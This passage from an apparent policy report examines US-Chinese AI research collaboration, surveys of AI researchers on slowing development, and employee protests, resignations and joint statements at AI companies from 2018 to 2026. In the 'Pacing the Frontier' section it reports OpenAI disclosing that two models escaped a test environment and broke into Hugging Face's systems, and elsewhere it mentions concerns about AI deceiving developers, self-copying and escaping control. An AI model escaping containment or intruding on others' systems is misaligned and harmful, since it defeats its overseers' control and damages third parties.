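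US-Chinese collaboration grew in absolute terms from 2000 to 2021 but fell increasingly far below the level expected from the two countries' size. This relative decline began long before the China Initiative, so recent politics cannot fully explain it. Gallo and colleagues also found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had been building closer ties with both the United States and China. Researchers there may be better placed to pass messages between the two sides than those in Britain and Germany, which have moved towards the United States and away from China.

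The latest edition of Stanford's index does not count joint papers, but WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* gives a more recent figure for the NeurIPS conference. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024, so the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. An AI coding tool did the counting and the journalist checked only some of the results by hand, so such small changes may mean nothing. Even if each of the 141 papers had ten different authors, only about 1,400 of the conference's more than 25,000 authors took part.

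WIRED also found that 63 papers with American authors used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 106 papers with Chinese authors used Meta's Llama models. Researchers clearly value work from the other country, but they can download a model without speaking to the people who made it.

### Where leading researchers trained and where they work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) samples more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors. It continues the MacroPolo study that counted Chinese graduates in American laboratories in 2022.

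| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |

American laboratories still depend on people educated in China, whose share of researchers working in the United States rose by another four percentage points. But more Chinese graduates now stay in China. Far fewer American graduates work in China, about one for every thirty Chinese graduates working in the United States.

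This imbalance affects what each side can learn about the other. Thousands of people in American laboratories have old classmates in Beijing or Shanghai and can read what Chinese researchers write, while hardly any American-educated researchers are in the equivalent position in Chinese laboratories. An American researcher who wants to know whether counterparts in China would support a limit on AI will probably have to ask a Chinese-born colleague, whom both governments may distrust for having such contacts.

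### What a joint paper says about loyalty

A joint paper shows that its authors can communicate and that they trust each other's work enough to put their names to it, and it may leave them with a lasting contact. It gives little reason to expect that they would put each other's interests, or a shared concern about safety, above their own government's demands. European science was more international in the years before 1914 than it had ever been, yet its leading figures still supported their countries' war efforts.

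Databases also record authors' employers rather than their nationalities or friendships. A paper by a professor in California and a former student who has moved home to Shanghai counts as US-Chinese, but one by an American and a Chinese citizen who both work at Stanford counts as American, though these two may know each other just as well. A paper with a single author can count as international if that person has posts in both countries.

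More seriously, publication data mostly covers researchers outside the companies that build frontier models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, but only about 11% of 2024 AI papers whose authors' employers are known. Universities produced 68% of those papers. The engineers who could delay a frontier model have almost no opportunity to publish with a competitor abroad. A fall in joint papers therefore points to weaker academic contact but is weak evidence of whether staff at OpenAI and DeepSeek would cooperate.

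### What researchers have told surveys

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, in 2018, and about 17% responded. Respondents had the most trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in Chinese technology companies or any country's military.

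Zhang and colleagues also found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed them working on military logistics. This fits the earlier history of refusal, in which people found it easier to reject one clearly defined use than a whole programme. But the distrust of Chinese companies is a bad sign for joint restraint, because researchers who would welcome a limit might not believe those companies would keep to it.

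The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about working with the US Defense Department. Catherine Aiken and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about it. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. News coverage at the time had focused on employees' protests against military contracts, but most respondents evidently did not share the protesters' views.

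Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the official American race policy, so they are best read as a record of opinion before AI became a central national issue.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited everyone who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 people, about 15%, responded. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%.

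In a question closer to the subject of restraint, respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

That instruction removes the usual objection that a slowdown would help China, yet only about a third of respondents preferred a slower pace. In assurance game terms, many researchers would not have ranked joint restraint first, so better trust between the two countries would not have been enough to persuade them. They might answer differently now, after three more years of very rapid progress.

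A 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a US-based scientific society, found something similar. Its survey had 475 respondents, about half of them in North America and a fifth in Asia. Although 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control AGI. Full control is a very strict condition, so some of that 70% might still accept a shorter or narrower pause.

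Support for regulation is broader. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in late 2024 and published the results in April 2025. More than half worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, about the same share as among the American public. Pew did not ask about slowing down alongside China, which experts who support domestic rules might still oppose.

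### The missing survey of researchers in China

None of these surveys compares American and Chinese researchers' willingness to slow down, and apparently no other published survey does. Some include Chinese respondents, but people who publish at international conferences and answer questionnaires in English are unlikely to represent everyone building AI in China.

The closest Chinese equivalent is probably *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a survey that Yi Zeng and Kang Sun of the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing published in 2023. Zeng and Sun asked respondents, including AI students and researchers, whether human-level AI was possible and desirable, but not whether they would give anything up to delay it.

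Filling the gap by assuming that the two groups think alike would be risky. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had studied in Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Researchers who differ that much on a technical forecast might also differ on the value of a slowdown.

A direct survey in China would be difficult because foreign organisations need official approval to run one, and respondents may not believe that their answers are anonymous. In 2019 Jeffrey Ding, then at the University of Oxford, said that debate over AI ethics was "completely off limits" for Chinese scientists, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*. AI safety is no longer off limits, and Xi himself now discusses it. But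 it is much safer for a researcher to endorse "controllable" AI in public than to say that China should stop trying to lead.

Political scientists use list experiments to ask sensitive questions. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and give the first a short list of harmless statements, such as four. The second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

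Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. A direct survey of Chinese AI researchers could be just as misleading about their support for official policy. A list experiment would need a large sample, however, because even with 250 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

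### From answers to action

In the West, too, the people who matter most may be the least likely to respond. Employees of frontier AI companies sign confidentiality agreements and may worry that an honest answer will reach their employer. Researchers who no longer publish do not appear on lists of conference authors. Grace and colleagues offered respondents $50, which should have drawn in some people without strong opinions, but 85% of those invited did not answer. If 35% of the 15% who responded want a slower pace, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 5% to 90%. The extremes are very unlikely, but nobody knows the true share as precisely as the 35% figure suggests.

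Opinions also do not reliably lead people to make personal sacrifices. A person can say in a survey that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and still keep working on it, perhaps because they think resigning would change nothing or that a careful person in the job is better than a careless one. Signing an open letter is riskier than answering an anonymous survey, but usually much less risky than leaving a job. The small British survey that Belfield used is more informative because it recorded whether respondents had already left a company over a harmful product, though not whether the product was ever cancelled.

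Surveys could better measure the conditions for joint restraint by asking researchers in both countries whether they would stop a particular kind of work if half of their counterparts abroad did the same, and what share of those counterparts they expect would keep such a promise. The answers would show how many researchers already want joint restraint and how many hold back mainly because they doubt the other side. Offering respondents a real conditional pledge to sign would test this much better than another question about the probability of disaster.

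## Collective action by AI employees in Western companies, 2018 to 2026

Nobody has yet offered AI researchers a conditional pledge of that kind. But since 2018, employees of Western companies have signed letters, resigned and sometimes lost their jobs over what their employers do with AI. These actions are better evidence than survey answers, because some participants made sacrifices and outsiders can check what followed.

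### Project Maven and the promise Google dropped

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The next month about 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned.

In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Belfield adds that in October Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

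Google's Maven decision counts as restraint, since the company gave up a particular use of AI mainly because its employees protested. Most of the signers took little risk, as Google was competing hard for people with their skills. The protest did not change what the American military did, because the Defense Department continued the programme with other contractors. The data company Palantir became the best known of them.

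Google's promise lasted until February 2025, when the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In April 2026 Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified military AI work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The employees of 2018 had won a promise that only management could enforce, and management could later cite the national race as a respectable reason to withdraw it.

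### Fewer wins and more dismissals

Google's staff won again when the company eventually abandoned Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that journalists had revealed in August 2018. Belfield quotes two employees who circulated the protest letter and were already calling it "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" to organise against one dubious project after another. Some 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day in November 2018 over sexual harassment, which shows how many people could act together when the grievance was about their own workplace.

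In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) counted employee actions at Google and Microsoft reported in American newspapers. A search for stories about the companies' staff returned 11,859 articles. Two people narrowed these to 154 and extracted 153 separate actions, dating from the late 1980s to March 2025. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16%. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status (28%), while war and the treatment of Palestinians together accounted for 14%.

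The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla suspects that tougher management explains part of the decline but notes that newspapers may also have lost interest. The count omits actions the press didn't report, and it overlaps by only about 40% with another database of protests in the technology industry. It is therefore better evidence of the kinds of protest that took place than of their number.

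Abdalla also argues that successes like Maven and Dragonfly have become rarer because companies have learned from them. Managers punish protesters more often, and some contracts now bar a company from cancelling because its staff object. Both changes would affect Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, but Google kept the contract. Everything PR News reports that Google dismissed people who took part, and the protesters' campaign put the number at about 50.

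Microsoft also dismissed several employees who protested against its work for Israel. But in September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The press reports and the protests both put pressure on Microsoft, and it is hard to say which mattered more. As with Maven, the customer could look for another supplier, and the unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

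Abdalla asked current and recent employees of Google and Microsoft who had taken part in protests to rank 37 kinds of action by risk and impact. They thought riskier actions generally had more impact. For example, they considered resigning in protest slightly riskier than leaving quietly and much more effective. Only five people completed the whole exercise, so the ranking reflects a few activists' expectations rather than measured effects.

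### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most important refusal so far came from Anthropic's management, and employees of its competitors supported it. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that the terms at issue prohibited using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

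In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The disagreement was substantive, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons outright and lets agencies buy a great deal of personal data about Americans.

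Employees of Google and OpenAI then published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their own executives to stand by the same two limits, and argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that another would give in. They thought this tactic could work only as long as employees did not know where their counterparts stood. In game-theory terms, they were trying to solve an assurance problem between companies by creating common knowledge. Several hundred people had signed by the deadline and nearly 900 a few days later, most of them from Google. Signers could remain anonymous, which protected them but made the letter a weaker commitment.

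The executives did not stand together. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement respected both limits. Critics replied that it allowed all lawful purposes and that its limits largely restated existing law. In early March, after more criticism, some of it from its own staff, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement.

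The letter may have helped improve the wording of OpenAI's contract, but it did not stop one company from replacing another within a day, which was what the signers had most wanted to prevent.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, signing as individuals. They were defending a competitor's right to refuse military work, but they appealed partly to the national race, arguing that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness.

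Officials had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not do things the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

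On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

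If the September ruling stands, refusal will be more dangerous for companies than losing a contract. The majority worried about what a supplier with objections might build into its model. By that reasoning, the government has more reason to distrust a company's principles when the company has more control over how its AI behaves.

Anthropic kept its limits despite considerable losses, which counts as restraint by a company, but the government mostly found other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Belfield had described AI employees as veto players whose agreement the government needed. To block the work in 2026, employees would have had to veto it at all eight companies.

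### The union at Google DeepMind

The day after Google announced its April contract, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. In October she resigned over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. Several colleagues had also recently left or were about to leave over military work, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

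Liguori also published the employment agreement that DeepMind's researchers sign. It forbids them from ever sharing negative opinions about the company, even after they leave. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is looking to change these agreements, including for people who have signed them. This would matter because a resignation can persuade others only if the person who resigns can explain it, which Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos.

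Some of those who stayed at Google DeepMind want a union. On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on whether the company must negotiate with them. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relying on a WIRED report, says that about 1,000 people would be covered, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. A union official complained that managers had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google answered that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. In early December Steinhorn expected a vote soon.

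Most unions focus on pay, but the organisers at DeepMind also want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armed forces automate killing. Management's lawyers say the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They have a fairly strong case under British law, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to discuss more. The staff could therefore win the vote and still have no formal say over military contracts. However, their union could call a lawful strike over pay or conditions, and managers would have to take that into account when assigning projects.

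This progression from ethical protest to union is fairly common. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that when technology workers protest over a social issue, labour organising at the same company becomes more likely six months to a year later. The protest creates ties between colleagues and conflict with management. Mazo explained in Tech Policy Press' *Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push* that employees who had protested on social issues had "largely either experienced retaliation or been ignored", and concluded that they and their bosses did not share the same goals.

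### "Pacing the Frontier"

All of these protests concerned what AI is used for. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies first organised on a large scale around the pace of AI development. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it.

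The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said only that the world might one day need this option and did not yet have the means to use it. They did not ask any company to slow down or propose a speed or a date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, said the signers he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

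An archived copy of the statement lists 1,171 signers, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 by 29 July. The names near the top of the list are more notable than the number of signers.

| Company | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
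| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

An employee whose chief scientist has signed takes almost no risk by signing too. That partly explains why so many employees signed, and it means their number is little evidence of what they would give up. The executives' signatures are more informative, because executives could slow their own companies down and were saying publicly that they would not feel able to do it alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate, and he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government.

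Critics, including the economist Christian Catalini, asked why China would wait. This objection does not quite answer the request, because a government would need tools for checking a rival's pace before it could make its own restraint depend on China's. But the objection does point to a gap, since all the companies in the table are American and the signers addressed only the US government. One signer, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, described himself as a foreign national and called an American-backed effort essential for "the liberties of the free world", which is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

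A second objection is that the signers' employers would benefit from a mandatory slowdown. If every company had to slow down at the same time, none would lose its place, and smaller competitors might find it harder to catch up. This does not make the signers insincere, since someone in a race who feared where it was going would also want a rule that binds everyone. But it gives officials who already distrust the companies an easy reason to dismiss the signers.

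The government delayed some AI models that summer, though not because of the statement. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These cases show that the government can delay a frontier model within weeks when it sees a security threat. But these limits applied to release, and a company can keep using a model for its own research while the public waits.

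### A resignation and the September appeals

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

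Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, but he stayed in his job.

Within four days the heads of both companies had called for a coordinated slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a response to Coxon's post, though both men had made similar calls before. In a 12 September essay, Amodei asked the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development and, at the very least, not to use AI to make biological weapons. Altman asked the government to help arrange a slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for it. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc,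 2026) reports that Elon Musk joined their call.

The following day Trump said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, but conceded that "we can put guardrails". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and intelligent president. He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage and put him on loudspeaker. Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

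House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a fuller argument, quoted in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). He opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States, and he thought rushed legislation would also make the country lose the race. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. But the heads of those companies had just said that they could not slow down without the government, so each side was asking the other to act first and neither had to act.

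Amodei's essay also shows how hard it is for someone in his position to speak to both governments. He wanted a speed limit that China would accept, and he also wanted the United States to keep refusing to sell China advanced chips. He could defend both positions as ways to reduce risk, but an official in Beijing could see them as a plan to preserve the American lead. A professor at the University of Hong Kong called the essay "self-serving editorializing", and the Chinese government rejected the American debate as fear-mongering.

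These were about the best conditions persuasion has had. The heads of three leading companies agreed in public and could easily get the president's attention. He was due to meet AI executives by the end of the month, according to CNA's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance* (2026). Despite this access, they failed to persuade him to slow down, mainly because he did not accept that the danger was serious and because he valued winning so highly. The pressure may have contributed to the later talks between Trump and Xi on AI safety, but Trump was already talking about guardrails before he rejected a slowdown.

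### Whether to leave or stay

Coxon's decision revived an old argument among people who work on something they consider dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the International AI Safety Report, took Coxon's side on 8 October in an open letter titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the people he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that for years he had played down the arguments of colleagues who thought AI was unsafe, because he needed to believe it was safe in order to keep doing work he loved.

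Nearly everyone who stays at an AI company believes that they do more good inside than they could outside, and their salaries, shares and interesting work depend on their believing it. Bengio's confession suggests that such people should trust their own judgement less than they do, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Abdalla gives arguments for and against employees staying at their company. Those who stay keep their access to information and decision-makers, and petitions from staff have historically had more effect than petitions from outsiders. But many employees feel that they are too small a part of the company to matter, and a company has little reason to keep anyone who threatens its business. Abdalla thinks the case for staying weakens as companies change their policies and contracts to neutralise dissent.

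The effect of a resignation depends on the person's job. Losing a researcher who makes models more capable may slow a company a little, while losing a safety researcher doesn't slow it down and may make its models less safe. By this reasoning, Coxon had a stronger case for leaving than Hubinger would have. Bengio's advice probably appeals mainly to safety staff, and if they left, the people who remained would be those least worried about the risks.

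Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, so the problem is not specific to Anthropic. An outside evaluator can study several companies and publish its findings, but it depends on those companies for access and cannot order them to stop.

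Resignations have so far affected public debate more than the companies' output. Nobody has reported that a model came out late because Coxon or Benton left. One departure takes away little labour, but it can be very persuasive, because people tend to believe someone who has given up a valuable job to say something. The first few resignations are probably the most persuasive. If hundreds of researchers resigned with similar letters, each letter would attract less attention, but the loss of labour would begin to matter more.

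### How much leverage employees have left

| Action | Limit on use or pace | Cost to participants | Result for the company | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | Use | Low for signers; about a dozen resigned | Google left, then returned to military AI | Other contractors did the work |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | Use | About 50 dismissals | Google kept the contract | None |
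| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Use | Low, and signers could be anonymous | OpenAI changed some wording but took the work | The Pentagon replaced Anthropic |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Use | Time and some risk to careers | Possible changes to gagging clauses; recognition undecided | None so far |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Pace | Almost none | It asked for none | No clear effect |
| September resignations and appeals, 2026 | Pace | High for those who resigned | Chief executives repeated their calls to slow down | Trump refused |

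Employees have had the most success when they asked their own company to give up one specific use of its technology. A manager can agree to that without waiting for competitors, and employees can tell whether the company has done it. But the concession does not restrain the state if another company will take the contract. It is harder to get even one company to slow its AI development, because it would fall behind competitors in its main business. No group of employees in this record has yet threatened to stop work until their company slowed down.

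In principle, frontier researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind worries so much about losing them that it has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori thinks the companies could not withstand a strike, since models like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need constant maintenance. Jobs in the wider industry are much less secure. In July union leaders delivered a petition from 4,500 Google employees asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026), and Meta was cutting a tenth of its staff. The few hundred people at the centre of model development have much more bargaining power than the thousands around them, who have usually supplied most of the petition signatures.

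AI is also taking over the work that Liguori describes. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing the large majority of the code its engineers added to the company's software, as Nolan reports. This does not mean that AI does most of the research, which also involves deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. But it does suggest that a strike by ordinary engineers would slow the company less each year. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they need to form a union now, before the company can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

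Automation may make a few people more powerful for a while. If AI does the routine work, progress depends more on the few people who choose its direction, and a company would find it very hard to replace all of them in a month. Many of them are the senior scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike the Maven protesters, who had to persuade their managers, these scientists are managers themselves. They could stop one kind of work, such as training a successor model without human review, and publish their conditions for resuming it.

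They have not done so because each thinks a competitor would carry on, a reason Coxon refused to accept. A joint decision by four or five American companies would remove part of that fear, although their lawyers would worry about antitrust law and the Pentagon might treat a company that took part as it treated Anthropic. The rest of the fear concerns laboratories in China, whose staff had no part in any of these letters.

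## Joint action by Chinese and Western AI researchers

Researchers in China and the West have signed joint statements about AI since at least 2018. They have backed a statement with a boycott once, against a university in South Korea, and it succeeded within a week.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Press reports suggested that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised a protest letter. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that more than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University.

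The signers would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until it ruled out AI weapons without "meaningful human control". KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised that the university would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on such weapons. The signers accepted this and ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

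KAIST gave way quickly because its reputation depended on foreign visitors and co-authors, whom it could not replace at home. The demand was also narrow enough for one person to grant. Signing did not weaken any signer's own country against a rival, and the signers risked little more than a few trips and joint papers.

It was also a small concession. Shin said the centre was for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, so he may have given up nothing he had planned. The centre stayed open, the boycotters had no way to inspect it, and Hanwha could still build weapons with its own engineers. The only restraint the boycott achieved was one university's promise about one use. A similar boycott would put much less pressure on a frontier AI company, which needs neither visiting professors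 nor joint papers.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The longest-running joint effort on advanced AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023. Its four founders are Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The participants meet in private for a few days and then publish a statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* summarises the first four meetings, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) describes the fifth.

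| Meeting | Main worry | What the signers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse of AI and loss of control | Registration of powerful models; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Particular dangerous behaviours | Red lines on self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice, September 2024 | A catastrophe that crosses borders | Emergency agreements between states; evidence of safety from developers; funds for research on verification |
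| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers or escapes control | Safety assurances from developers; red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by small groups | Joint prevention by governments |

The demands have changed over time. The Oxford statement called on companies to spend much more on safety, and anyone with access to their accounts could check whether they had. The Beijing statement described what AI systems must never do, and the Venice and Shanghai statements addressed how states might verify such limits and respond to an emergency. The London statement warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year.

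The London request is probably the easiest for governments to accept, because both sides want to keep such tools from criminals and can cooperate without slowing their own companies. It would also do the least to restrain a race, because companies could continue at the same pace.

The best-known signers are professors and heads of institutes. According to the participant list *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements. These signers have excellent reputations and some access to officials, but they do not decide when a company trains its next model.

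The Beijing red lines do little to bind AI companies. One of them says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, yet Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is aiming for a "fully self-training" model. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie described self-improvement as a critical path to human-level AI while also warning of new risks to human oversight. American companies are also working towards self-improving AI. Any of these companies could claim to respect the red line, since a manager who approves a training run has arguably given explicit human approval.

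The Beijing meeting may have affected policy. In May 2024, two months after it, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to define risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge resembles the Beijing red lines, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar plans in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments organised the pledge.

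Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to prevent loss of control of AI may also reflect researchers' influence. Yao, Zhang and their colleagues had used similar language for years and had access to officials. But Xi could have taken it from Chinese policy documents that already mentioned the risk. Nobody has published evidence that connects a dialogue between researchers to a decision by either government.

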